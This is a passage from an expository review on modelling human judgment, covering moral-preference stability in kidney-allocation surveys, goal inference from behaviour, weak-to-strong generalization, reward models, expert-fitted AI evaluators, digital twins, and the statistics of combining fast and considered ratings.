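If she makes no phone call, equal weights on grades and test scores would agree with her considered ratings at .99, because her considered weights are nearly equal. The model does worse than that even when haste only swaps her two weights. If she ignores grades when she hurries, asking her once whether grades matter to her would improve the model more than collecting another thousand fast ratings.

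### Unstable answers about who should get a kidney

These calculations count whatever the model leaves out of the officer's fast ratings as a loss of accuracy, except where C is positive. Moral questions are a good place to examine whether such inconsistency is noise, because there is usually no recorded outcome to settle them. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies has usable data from 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of imaginary patients. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

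Three of these six pairs were easy, and people gave their usual answer to them at least 99% of the time. The other three were hard. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years for a kidney, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. For the hard pairs, people gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any pair.

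Someone who gives the same answer 86% of the time gives a different one 14% of the time, but any two of her answers will differ from each other more than 14% of the time. Based on the averages and the spread between people, two answers by the same person to the same hard pair would have differed about one time in five.

Haste does not seem to explain the instability. Answers that took at least nine seconds were no more stable than the rest. On the hard pair described above, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on answers that matched it. But about half of all answers to repeated pairs took six seconds or less, so the study compares fast judgments with slightly slower ones and cannot show what people would say after an hour of thought.

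Boerstler and colleagues found that the closeness of the choices explained people's wavering better. They estimated the weights each person gave the features and used them to score both patients in every pair. On the hard pairs, the gap between the two scores correlated .43 with stability, so people wavered most when the scores were close. Noise would produce this pattern, because a small random disturbance can reverse a choice only if the scores are nearly equal. Boerstler and colleagues point out that indifference would produce it too. A person who thinks two patients have equally strong claims can choose either without contradicting herself.

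If someone is indifferent between two patients and a model puts patient A very slightly ahead, the model will give the kidney to A every time, while the person would have chosen B about half the time. Removing the inconsistency changes who loses out, as with the program at St George's. A model that reports a near-tie instead of picking a patient would represent an indifferent person better.

Near-ties are also the most informative cases for estimating someone's weights. Active learning, in which a program chooses the questions it expects to be most informative, therefore tends to ask about the cases where answers are least stable. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) advises researchers to consider how much they expect people's preferences and responses to vary before using active learning. Rawls would have excluded many answers about near-ties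 because people give them with hesitation. Excluding them makes the data less noisy but gives an analyst less information about the point at which the person switches from one choice to the other.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in people's policies by fitting a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with about 74% for models of two different people. The difference is surprisingly small, but most of the disagreement between a person's sessions probably comes from fitting models to so few answers. When they fitted the same kind of model to an imaginary person who always followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on only 88% of pairs. They took the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that real people changed how they decided. But models of someone with a fixed policy and ordinary noise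 would also agree on fewer than 88% of pairs, so a fairer comparison would add noise to the imaginary person's answers.

### Learning, missing facts and conflicting values

Suppose a man sees the same pair of patients in ten sessions and chooses patient A six times. If he switched at random, an analyst should treat the variation as noise. If he chose B in the first four sessions and A in the last six, he may have made up his mind, in which case his early answers are out of date. If he chose A whenever he imagined that the patient's children were small, he was following a rule, and the variation came from a fact that the question left out. His stability is 60% in all three cases, and a model fitted to all ten answers would treat them alike.

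In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the kidney survey with up to five sessions and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. As in the earlier study, their answers were less stable when their scores for the two patients were close. This time, the researchers estimated the weights from pairs other than the repeated ones, so unstable answers to the repeated pairs could not have affected the scores.

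Some people's policies did change. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart in time, although the correlation was only −.12. Ordinary noise cannot explain this, because it would make sessions two days apart differ as much as sessions ten days apart. Keswani and colleagues also studied the 153 people whose answers and session models were both relatively unstable, training a model on one session and using it to predict each person's later choices. In three of four such tests, the model made more errors the further ahead it predicted. A gradual change of policy would cause this, but so would growing carelessness in the later sessions.

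Another 147 people gave relatively stable answers and had relatively stable models, but over the sessions they came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have tired and relied on one consideration to save effort, in which case a developer might prefer their early answers. The participants may instead have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better. Researchers cannot tell from the choices alone which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also collecting people's reasons.

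An analyst who misjudges why a person's answers changed will choose the wrong remedy. Giving recent answers more weight is sensible if the person has learned something, but it wastes good data if the variation is noise. Averaging all the answers reduces noise, but if the person has changed their mind, it mixes their old view with their current one. Neither method helps if the answers depend on a fact that the question omits.

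For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public and asked them to explain their views. Four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered as they explained. One first said that a patient's working hours should not count, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life after a transplant. These changes came from the reflection that a considered judgment requires, not from carelessness.

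Six participants were unsure of their decisions, and some said that more information about the patients might change them. Someone who fills such gaps with different assumptions on different days will answer inconsistently, and the cues will not show why. Others had conflicting values, such as helping the patient in most urgent need and helping the one who would live longest. One participant chose a patient with a dependent child over one who would gain more years, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A model with fixed weights would make the same choice without representing the participant's doubt.

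The interviews also show that a weighted sum can discard consistent judgments. Half the participants applied thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. A weighted sum counts a second dependent as much as the first, but one participant cared whether a patient had any dependents and not whether there were one or two, because losing a parent seemed terrible for the children in either case.

But people do not necessarily describe what they want more accurately after reflection. When the interviewers asked participants how they had decided, many confused their own strategy with the one they would recommend as a general policy. A person may reasonably want a hospital to follow stricter rules than she would follow herself. Developers who collect considered judgments therefore have to make clear whether they are asking what people would do themselves or what policy they would recommend.

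### Separating what a person wants from her mistakes

Considered judgments take a lot of effort to collect. An alternative is to infer what a person wants from her ordinary behaviour, but Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this is difficult even with unlimited data. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this "the easy goal inference problem" and considered it wide open.

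The table predicts the person perfectly, so a machine that followed it would repeat her mistakes. To do better, the machine needs a model of her errors that identifies which parts of her behaviour to discard. A developer cannot find that model by the usual method of improving predictive accuracy, because the most accurate prediction of her behaviour includes the errors. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair". He doubted that describing how people depart from their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely.

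Judgmental bootstrapping uses a simple error model that treats whatever the fitted equation reproduces as the judge's policy and everything else as a mistake. It therefore counts the hurried officer's neglect of grades as part of her policy.

Christiano accepted that a simple error model can be good enough in narrow domains. He thought it could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Most experiments on judgmental bootstrapping use narrow tasks with a few agreed cues, which may be one reason the method usually succeeds in them.

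One reply to Christiano is that his table must include considered judgments, such as what the officer would say after an hour with the transcript and a call to the teacher. A machine could then use her own considered answer to correct her mistakes. Someone would still have to decide which conditions of reflection count, because she might reach one conclusion if she read the essay first and another if she read the transcript first, and the table contains both. Choosing good conditions is a much smaller task than describing every human error.

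A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that where a preference is unclear, a machine could try to increase the person's ability to act on her own choices, even if this predictably satisfies her preferences less well. In the kidney survey, this might mean letting the person decide near-ties. This is a sensible precaution when the machine can tell that it is uncertain. But it would not help with an officer who always ignores grades in her fast ratings, because nothing in those ratings shows that her preference is unclear.

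Stuart Armstrong (not the forecasting researcher cited in earlier sections) and Mindermann (2017) proved a related result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to work out both R and p from it.

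Their first theorem is that any reward function R is compatible with any behaviour π, because one possible planner ignores R and always produces π.

The officer who ignores grades may not care about them, in which case her fast ratings express her values perfectly. She may care about them but skip the transcript to save time. In principle, she may even want the weakest possible class and always be wrong about which applicants are weak. Her ratings would be the same in all three cases, so collecting more of them would not show which is true. Whatever policy a machine follows, there is also some reward function compatible with the officer's behaviour under which the machine's loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

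Scientists often deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that generates its planner and reward function. They showed that absurd explanations can be almost as short as the shortest possible one:

1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour, and apply one to the other to get her policy.
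2. Define a new reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.
3. Add a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

In the resulting explanation, she never makes a mistake. Each step needs only a short piece of code, so this explanation is at most slightly longer than the simplest one. A similar trick reverses the values the explanation assigns to her. If a planner that pursues R produces her behaviour, then a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward function produces the same behaviour when given −R. So the explanation in which she wants the opposite of what she appears to want is about as simple as the original.

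The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The results hold for languages that can express these few operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that sensible explanations are much more complex than the absurd ones, but they have not proved this conjecture. Their main argument is that an accurate account of human bias needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even without the conjecture, preferring simplicity does not help much if it cannot distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

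The college can avoid much of this difficulty because it does not need to find R. The officer's considered ratings are also behaviour, so an analyst who has collected some of them can test whether a model of her fast ratings predicts them. The theorem does not prevent this, but it becomes relevant if someone claims that the considered ratings reveal what the officer really wants, since people can be biased when they think slowly too. She might, for example, settle on the answer that is easiest to defend to a committee.

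The theorem still applies if the analyst asks her which of her ratings were mistakes, because her reply is more behaviour that a planner could have distorted. But the analyst can then rely on a fairly modest assumption, that she usually means what she says. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative* for assumptions of this kind, which concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observations alone, but people must already share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

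Preferring the officer's verdict after an hour to her verdict after ninety seconds is also a normative assumption, and Rawls's conditions are a longer list of such assumptions. Few people would object to this one if she hadn't opened the transcript before giving the quicker verdict. It is harder to apply to the people in the kidney survey who came to rely on a single feature, because by their later answers they had more experience with the question but were perhaps thinking less about each patient.

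## Neural networks trained on human judgments, compared with their labellers

Goldberg's equations had 11 weights each. AI developers now fit neural networks with millions or billions of weights to judgments from large groups of people, whom they call labellers or raters. Such a network can take both an applicant's essay and her test scores as input, so nobody has to code the cues by hand. A network shows the bootstrapping effect if it is more accurate than the people whose judgments it learned from.

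To test for the effect, a researcher has to score the network and its labellers against the same criterion, which can be a recorded outcome, the judgments of other raters, or the same person's judgments on another occasion. Many studies report only how often the network agrees with its labellers. That cannot show a gain in accuracy, because a network that matched the admissions officer on every file would be exactly as accurate as she is.

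### Averaging the labels or memorising them

Suppose the officer rates one file ten times and her ratings average 6. If training penalises squared errors, the network does best by predicting 6, because the average is the number with the smallest total squared distance from the ten ratings. For choices, developers usually use a penalty called cross-entropy. If 70 of 100 labellers prefer answer A and the network gives A a probability of q, the average penalty is

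−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is .70. A developer who then always takes the likelier answer gets the labellers' majority verdict.

Files seldom repeat, so a network has to average out the noise in ratings across similar files, as a regression does. A network with enough weights can instead memorise each file's rating, noise included. Large networks can even learn randomly assigned labels, reproducing them perfectly on the training examples but doing no better than chance on new ones. Developers reduce memorisation by collecting more data, penalising large weights, or ending training once predictions of held-back labels stop improving.

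These precautions do not target a labeller's consistent mistakes. Those mistakes also appear in the held-out labels, and a network can copy them as a regression does.

### Chess networks that beat their players

Chess provides a clear test because games have outcomes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and another on games by players rated up to 1500. The networks learned to predict what came next in a text record of the moves, without being given the rules or the players' ratings.

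Such a network gives every possible move a probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 1, it picks each move with the probability it gave that move. At other temperatures, the usual method raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperatures near zero, the network almost always plays the most likely move.

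At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formulas, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% of the available points. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues rated the networks by having them play a chess program, while the players had earned their ratings mostly against people. The researchers calibrated the program's rating, but the two scales may still differ somewhat. That difference could matter for the 1300 network's lead of about 200 points, but it is unlikely to explain the 1000 network's lead of 450 to 500.

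Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, a network sampling at temperature 1 cannot outperform the best player it was trained on. At that temperature, a perfect imitator chooses each move like a player drawn at random from the pool, so its expected result is the average of theirs. A lower temperature makes the network favour the moves its players choose most often, as in a vote. A weak player may play sensibly for 20 moves and then lose the queen, but if different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder wins the vote. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 network's estimated chance of winning, averaged over its positions, from 37.8% to 40.0%, mostly through large improvements in a few positions.

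The proof also covers a single noisy expert, who sometimes plays the best move and otherwise picks at random from the legal moves. Suppose there are 30 legal moves and the expert picks at random 90% of the time. The best move then has a probability of 13% and every other move 3%, so a low-temperature network that has learned these probabilities always plays the best move. This works only because the expert's errors are scattered. If the expert makes one particular mistake in 60% of games, the network will make it every time, just as the program at St George's made the selectors' average prejudice decisive for every applicant near the cut-off.

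The 1500 network may have failed because its players' errors were less scattered. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy version of one rated 2000. In common positions, players' moves varied less in the data with higher rating limits. This is consistent with better players sharing more of their remaining errors, but the pattern comes from only three sets of games.

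### Other ways to surpass the sources

The chess networks resemble Goldberg's composite judge more than a model of one clinician, because they learned from many people. Learning from many people can also help a network in ways unrelated to noise. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two such ways, *selection* and *generalization*, from *denoising*. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. They then scored the models against the invented facts.

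In the denoising experiment, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. So for any given question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature, but at temperature 1 its accuracy was close to the experts' 20%.

Selection occurs when people write mostly about what they know. A lawyer who writes mostly about law, for example, has more influence on the model's legal answers than a cryptographer does. With enough experts who wrote this way, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts. A developer who assigns comparisons to raters at random loses this advantage, because each rater then judges as many cases outside her field as anyone else.

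Generalization means combining facts when no single expert knew all of them, such as who someone works for and where that employer is based. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

In the denoising experiment, Abreu and colleagues made the experts' errors independent, but they acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions. Their 80% therefore shows what voting can achieve under ideal conditions, and a developer with human raters should expect less.

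### Strong models taught by weaker ones

In 2023, OpenAI researchers studied a related question, whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small AI model in place of the human. They trained this supervisor on correct answers, had it label new cases, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

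PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment with photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student therefore closed 42% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model (7.6 of 18.3 percentage points).

On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. Rewarding the student during training for confidence in its own predictions raised the figure to nearly 80%. Both figures are based on comparisons with correct answers, so the students were more accurate than their supervisors. Students trained to predict which chatbot answers people prefer usually recovered only about 10%, measured by agreement with human raters' choices.

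These gains are only partly a bootstrapping effect. An equation fitted to the admissions officer's ratings gets its weights entirely from her, whereas GPT-4 had been trained on a vast amount of text before it was given any of the supervisor's labels. Its advantage partly resembles that of an actuarial formula, which draws on records the officer never saw. Burns and colleagues hoped the labels would draw out what the student model had already learned.

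The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. No example had been repeated by then, so the student was probably learning the supervisor's regular errors rather than memorising examples. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right in 70% of cases and the student agrees with it in 80%, the student must be repeating its mistakes in at least 10% of cases. Larger students repeated fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones.

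An experiment in the appendix comes closest to judgmental bootstrapping. Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor only some of the student's features, so that the student could in principle imitate it exactly. The student then improved little on its supervisor. When they instead trained the student on correct labels with some reversed at random, keeping the error rate the same, it became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels of an imitable supervisor, the student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. It removed the noise but kept the supervisor's bias, as a model of Hughes's corn judges would.

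Burns and colleagues warned that their main experiments could make the problem look easier than it is. Their student models seemed to have trouble imitating smaller models' mistakes, but future systems will probably be very good at imitating human mistakes.

### Which errors a student inherits

Later theory explains these results. According to *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), the student's gain approximately equals its *misfit*, the amount by which it still disagrees with the supervisor after training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, plus a remainder. The remainder disappears when the student matches a kind of averaged supervisor, similar to the composite judge.

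Disagreement can also mean that the student has lost something valuable. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for simple students that, like a regression, find the closest fit they can express. The supervisor's squared error has a part the student can express, E, and a part it cannot, D. The student inherits E and discards D. It also misses whatever part of the truth it cannot express, U. So

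supervisor's error = E + D  
student's error = E + U

and the student is more accurate if D is larger than U. Goldberg's condition for models of judges makes the same kind of comparison, between the errors that a model leaves out and the good judgment it leaves out with them.

A developer who picks the most accurate labellers may pick the wrong ones, because a labeller whose frequent mistakes follow no pattern may be a better teacher than one who makes a few mistakes that are easy to learn. Li and Cai describe two sets of supervisors with the same average squared error of 5, where the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

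Li and Cai also show that unlabelled cases and the supervisors' labels are not always enough to tell whether the student has improved. In one of their examples, the cases, the labels and the trained student are identical in two possible worlds, but learning from the supervisor lowers squared error by 3 in one and raises it by 1 in the other. Telling the two worlds apart requires some correct labels. The analyst who had only the officer's fast ratings faced the same problem.

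More labels do not always help a student outperform its teacher. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a linear model in which the student and teacher have the same abilities and training method. The student can outperform the teacher only if the number of teacher-labelled examples falls within certain ranges. With too few examples, the student learns too little, and with too many, it can reproduce the teacher's errors. The paper cites a large study of language models in which adding teacher labels eventually removed the student's advantage.

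Random errors in a person's ratings average out as more ratings are collected, but Zeinalpour and Najafi's teacher is a fitted model. The noise in its training data has become a fixed set of mistakes, which it repeats whenever it labels a similar case and which bias the student. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI labeller gets consistent labels but can no longer remove the labeller's errors by averaging more labels.

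Most of this theory concerns linear models or other simplified students. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) objects that many such results do not guarantee that practical training methods will produce the gain. Some evidence does come from real language models, however. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks and found that students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, students will gain less from AI supervisors.

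### Reward models

A reward model is the closest equivalent in AI development to Goldberg's models of clinicians. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose one, and the network learns to give each answer a score that accounts for their choices. Developers usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

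Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. If they are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's score is 1 point higher, A has a 73% chance, and if it is 2 points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

The formula estimates the strength of a preference from how inconsistent the choices are. If raters choose A over B 70% of the time, the best-fitting lead for A's score over B's is ln(.7/.3), or about .85. The lead is the same whether every rater chooses A seven times out of ten or 70% of the raters always choose A and the rest always choose B. The variation might be noise in the first case, but in the second every rater is consistent, and a single set of scores will misrepresent the minority every time. If half the raters always want short answers and half always want long ones, the model will give length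 no weight, even though every rater cares about it.

A reward model fitted to a pool of raters therefore models a composite judge. Whether it is more accurate than a single rater depends on what it is supposed to predict. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported that OpenAI's raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Its reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by raters whose data they were trained on, and 70% of those made by new raters. If the comparisons were equally hard, the models were slightly worse than another rater at predicting a new rater's choice.

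A model that had removed all the noise should score higher than 70%. Suppose every rater picks the more popular answer with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a model that always picks the popular answer agrees with a rater with probability p. If raters agree 73% of the time, p is about .84, so the model could reach 84%. The limit is lower if some comparisons are obvious and others are toss-ups, but it cannot fall below 73%. The 70% score therefore gives no evidence of a bootstrapping effect. Even a score of 80% would show only that the model predicted the popular answer better than one rater does, not that the answer was true or that raters would still prefer it after an hour of checking.

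A language model can also learn to agree well with raters without training on any human preferences. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained one this way to compare answers. They asked a model to answer a request, then to write a good answer to a slightly different request, and treated the second as the worse answer to the original request. On a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better, the evaluator's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same starting model reached 85.6% when trained in a similar way on human ratings.

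On another benchmark, the evaluator agreed with individual human raters 79% of the time, up from 78% before training. Agreement with individuals may have risen less because raters often disagree with each other, which limits how well any model can match them. An evaluator trained without the raters' choices is therefore a useful baseline for a reward model, just as a model with equal weights is a useful baseline for a model of a judge.

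### AI evaluators fitted to experts

Some developers now want AI evaluators to follow the standards of a few specialists instead of the preferences of a large pool of people. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, Forum AI, builds such evaluators. Staff interview senior experts about how they judge AI answers and turn their reasoning into written rules. Other experts apply the rules to a set of cases, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. The developers then revise an AI evaluator until it reproduces the resulting labels. The evaluator's instructions come largely from the experts' accounts of their own reasoning, and such accounts described the rheumatologists' policies badly. Forum AI tries to avoid this weakness by discussing concrete examples with the experts and testing the evaluator on their actual decisions.

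In the first application, which was to news, two experts judged whether about 160 AI answers were politically neutral. Their agreement was .72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The evaluator matched the settled verdict in 86% of cases. Goldfarb and colleagues fairly conclude that it tracks human verdicts well, but they do not report how often a single expert matched the settled verdict.

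About 100 of the 160 answers failed the test, so an alpha of .72 means that the experts agreed on roughly 87% of cases. When they disagreed on a yes-or-no question, the senior expert had to side with one of them. The experts therefore matched the final verdict about 93% of the time on average, more often than the evaluator did. This comparison favours the experts, because their own labels determined most of the verdicts. A fairer test would score a new expert and the evaluator against the same verdicts. Without such a test, there is no evidence that the evaluator improves on the experts.

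The experts' and evaluator's scores for identifying state-controlled sources are not directly comparable, because the experts' alpha of .69 corrects for chance agreement and the evaluator's F1 of .97 does not. F1 combines the share of flagged sources that are state-controlled with the share of state-controlled sources that are flagged. If one source in ten were state-controlled, an alpha of .69 would mean that the experts agreed on about 94% of sources.

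Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their evaluator with two AI systems that wrote their own rules for judging sources. Forum AI's evaluator was much better at identifying the sources its experts considered bad, with a chance-corrected agreement of .79 against .03 and .30. The other systems saw no expert labels and had one chance to revise their rules, so they could not have known exactly what standards this panel applied. The comparison shows that the written standards contain information about the panel's judgments, but not that those judgments are right. All these results concern agreement with other raters, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might have set different standards.

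Tests with known correct answers show that AI evaluators have biases of their own. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' answers to exam questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller model from its own family as right 71% of the time and a larger model from another family as right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller model was right 41% of the time and the larger one 51%. All nine judges were more generous to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. An evaluator can therefore agree well with experts on ordinary cases and still overlook errors it would make itself.

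### Models of one person

A college that wants to predict its own officer's decisions needs a model of her, and a model of a thousand raters is a poor substitute. But one person supplies few judgments, so researchers have tried giving a language model a lot of other information about the person and asking it to answer as she would.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and matched 69% of them. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own answers. The researchers divided the model's 69% by this 81% and reported a normalised accuracy of .85.

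This compares how well a person and a model of her match the answers she gave on another occasion, and the person did better. A model could also have a normalised accuracy above 1. Suppose the questions had two options and each person gave her usual answer equally reliably to all of them. Then 81% agreement between her two sets of answers would mean that she gave her usual answer 89% of the time, and a model that always gave it would score about 1.10. Only a score above 1 would show that the model represented her stable views better than a single set of her own answers does.

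Later studies call such simulations *digital twins*. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran 19 experiments with a panel of Americans and with twins built from extensive earlier data about the same people. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about .2. Noise in people's answers cannot explain such a low correlation, because a perfect model of each person would reach .71 even if the answers had a reliability of only .50. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. The low correlation suggests that this was because the twins gave much the same answer for different people, although removing noise would also reduce variation.

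## Training an AI against a model of a person's judgment

A developer who wants an AI to follow one person's considered judgment faces two problems that Goldberg did not. Goldberg's clinicians had already judged all 861 patients, but the developer must choose between collecting quick ratings and slow ones. The AI also keeps changing its answers during training as long as the model of the person gives the new ones higher scores, while the patients' test answers did not change in response to Goldberg's equations.

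### Many fast judgments or a few considered ones

Suppose a fast judgment of a chatbot's answer has a noise variance of 4 and a bias of .2 relative to the person's considered verdict. A considered judgment has a noise variance of 1 and no bias, but costs ten times as much. The average of n independent fast judgments of the same answer has a mean squared error of 4/n + .04, where .04 is the square of the bias. For the same money, you could average n/10 considered judgments, with a mean squared error of 10/n.

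| Budget, in fast judgments | Error if all are fast | Error if all are considered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | .44 | 1.00 |
| 100 | .08 | .10 |
| 1,000 | .044 | .010 |

With a small budget, fast judgments are better because the average of ten fast judgments has less noise than one considered judgment, and their bias is too small to matter. The two options are equally good at a budget of 150. At a budget of 1,000, considered judgments are better because most of the remaining error in the fast judgments is bias, which collecting more of them cannot reduce.

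In general, if a considered judgment costs c times as much, the noise variances are v_fast and v_considered, and the bias is b, the options are equal at

n = (c × v_considered − v_fast) / b²

Doubling the bias to .4 lowers the break-even budget from 150 to about 38, and halving it to .1 raises it to 600. If a considered judgment costs less than four times as much as a fast one, it is the better buy at any budget. A developer has to buy some considered judgments to estimate the bias, b.

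Nobody can judge the same answer 1,000 times without remembering it, so in practice a developer spreads the judgments over many answers and uses a model to pool judgments of similar ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the trade-off between the number of labels and their quality in this setting, using questions with known answers. A small language model supplied labels at a notional 10 cents each, and correct labels cost a dollar. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. Buying only cheap labels worked best with budgets up to $64, and buying only correct ones worked best with $1,024 or more. In between, a mixture did best. At $257, the best mixture had about nine cheap labels for every correct one, so roughly half of the money went to each kind.

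Bigger models needed fewer correct labels. Even 1,024 labels did not reliably bring out what a model with 8 billion parameters had learned, while 256 brought out most of what a model with 70 billion had learned. This favours using considered judgments to train large systems, at least on questions whose answers the system has already learned. A system has probably learned much less about how a particular person would choose between two kidney patients, so that person may have to supply more judgments than these experiments suggest.

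### Correcting fast judgments with considered ones

A developer can also use a few considered judgments to measure the bias in a large set of fast ones, and then subtract it. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this method for large sets of predictions from machine-learning systems, building on older techniques from survey statistics. The arithmetic is the same if a person's fast judgments replace the predictions.

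Suppose someone quickly rates 2,100 chatbot answers out of 10, then spends an hour on each of 100 that the developer has picked at random. Those 100 answers average 7.0 on the fast ratings and 6.4 on the considered ones, a gap of .6. The other 2,000 average 7.1 on the fast ratings. The corrected estimate of their average considered rating is 7.1 − .6 = 6.5. With n answers rated both ways and N others rated only quickly, the variance of the estimate is

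(variance of the gaps)/n + (variance of the fast ratings)/N

If the considered ratings have a standard deviation of 2, and the gaps between fast and considered ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the considered ratings, then the fast ratings have a variance of 5. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of .11, compared with .20 for the 100 considered ratings alone. Without the fast ratings, it would take 320 considered ratings to reach the same standard error.

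Whether this saves money depends on the prices. If a considered rating costs as much as ten fast ones, the combination costs as much as 3,100 fast ratings, while 320 considered ratings alone cost as much as 3,200. At those prices, even the best division of the money would save less than a quarter. If a considered rating takes an hour and a fast one takes half a minute, the combination costs a little over a third as much as the 320 considered ratings. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that the benefit also depends on whether the cheap rater makes larger errors in some cases than in others. If so, a developer can send those cases to the expensive rater.

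Poor fast ratings can make the estimate worse. If fast and considered ratings have the same spread, the correction helps only when their correlation is above .5, however many fast ratings there are. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the fast ratings by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, so that uninformative ratings count for little. In large samples, this is never worse than using the considered ratings alone. But in *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that in small samples it is worse unless the correlation between the two kinds of rating exceeds a level that depends on the number of considered ratings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 considered ratings.

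The correction assumes that the answers with considered ratings are a random sample of all the answers. If the person thinks longest about answers that look suspicious, the gap between fast and considered ratings on those answers will not apply to ordinary ones. If the fast ratings come from a model that the developer trained on the considered ratings, the model's errors will look smaller than they are.

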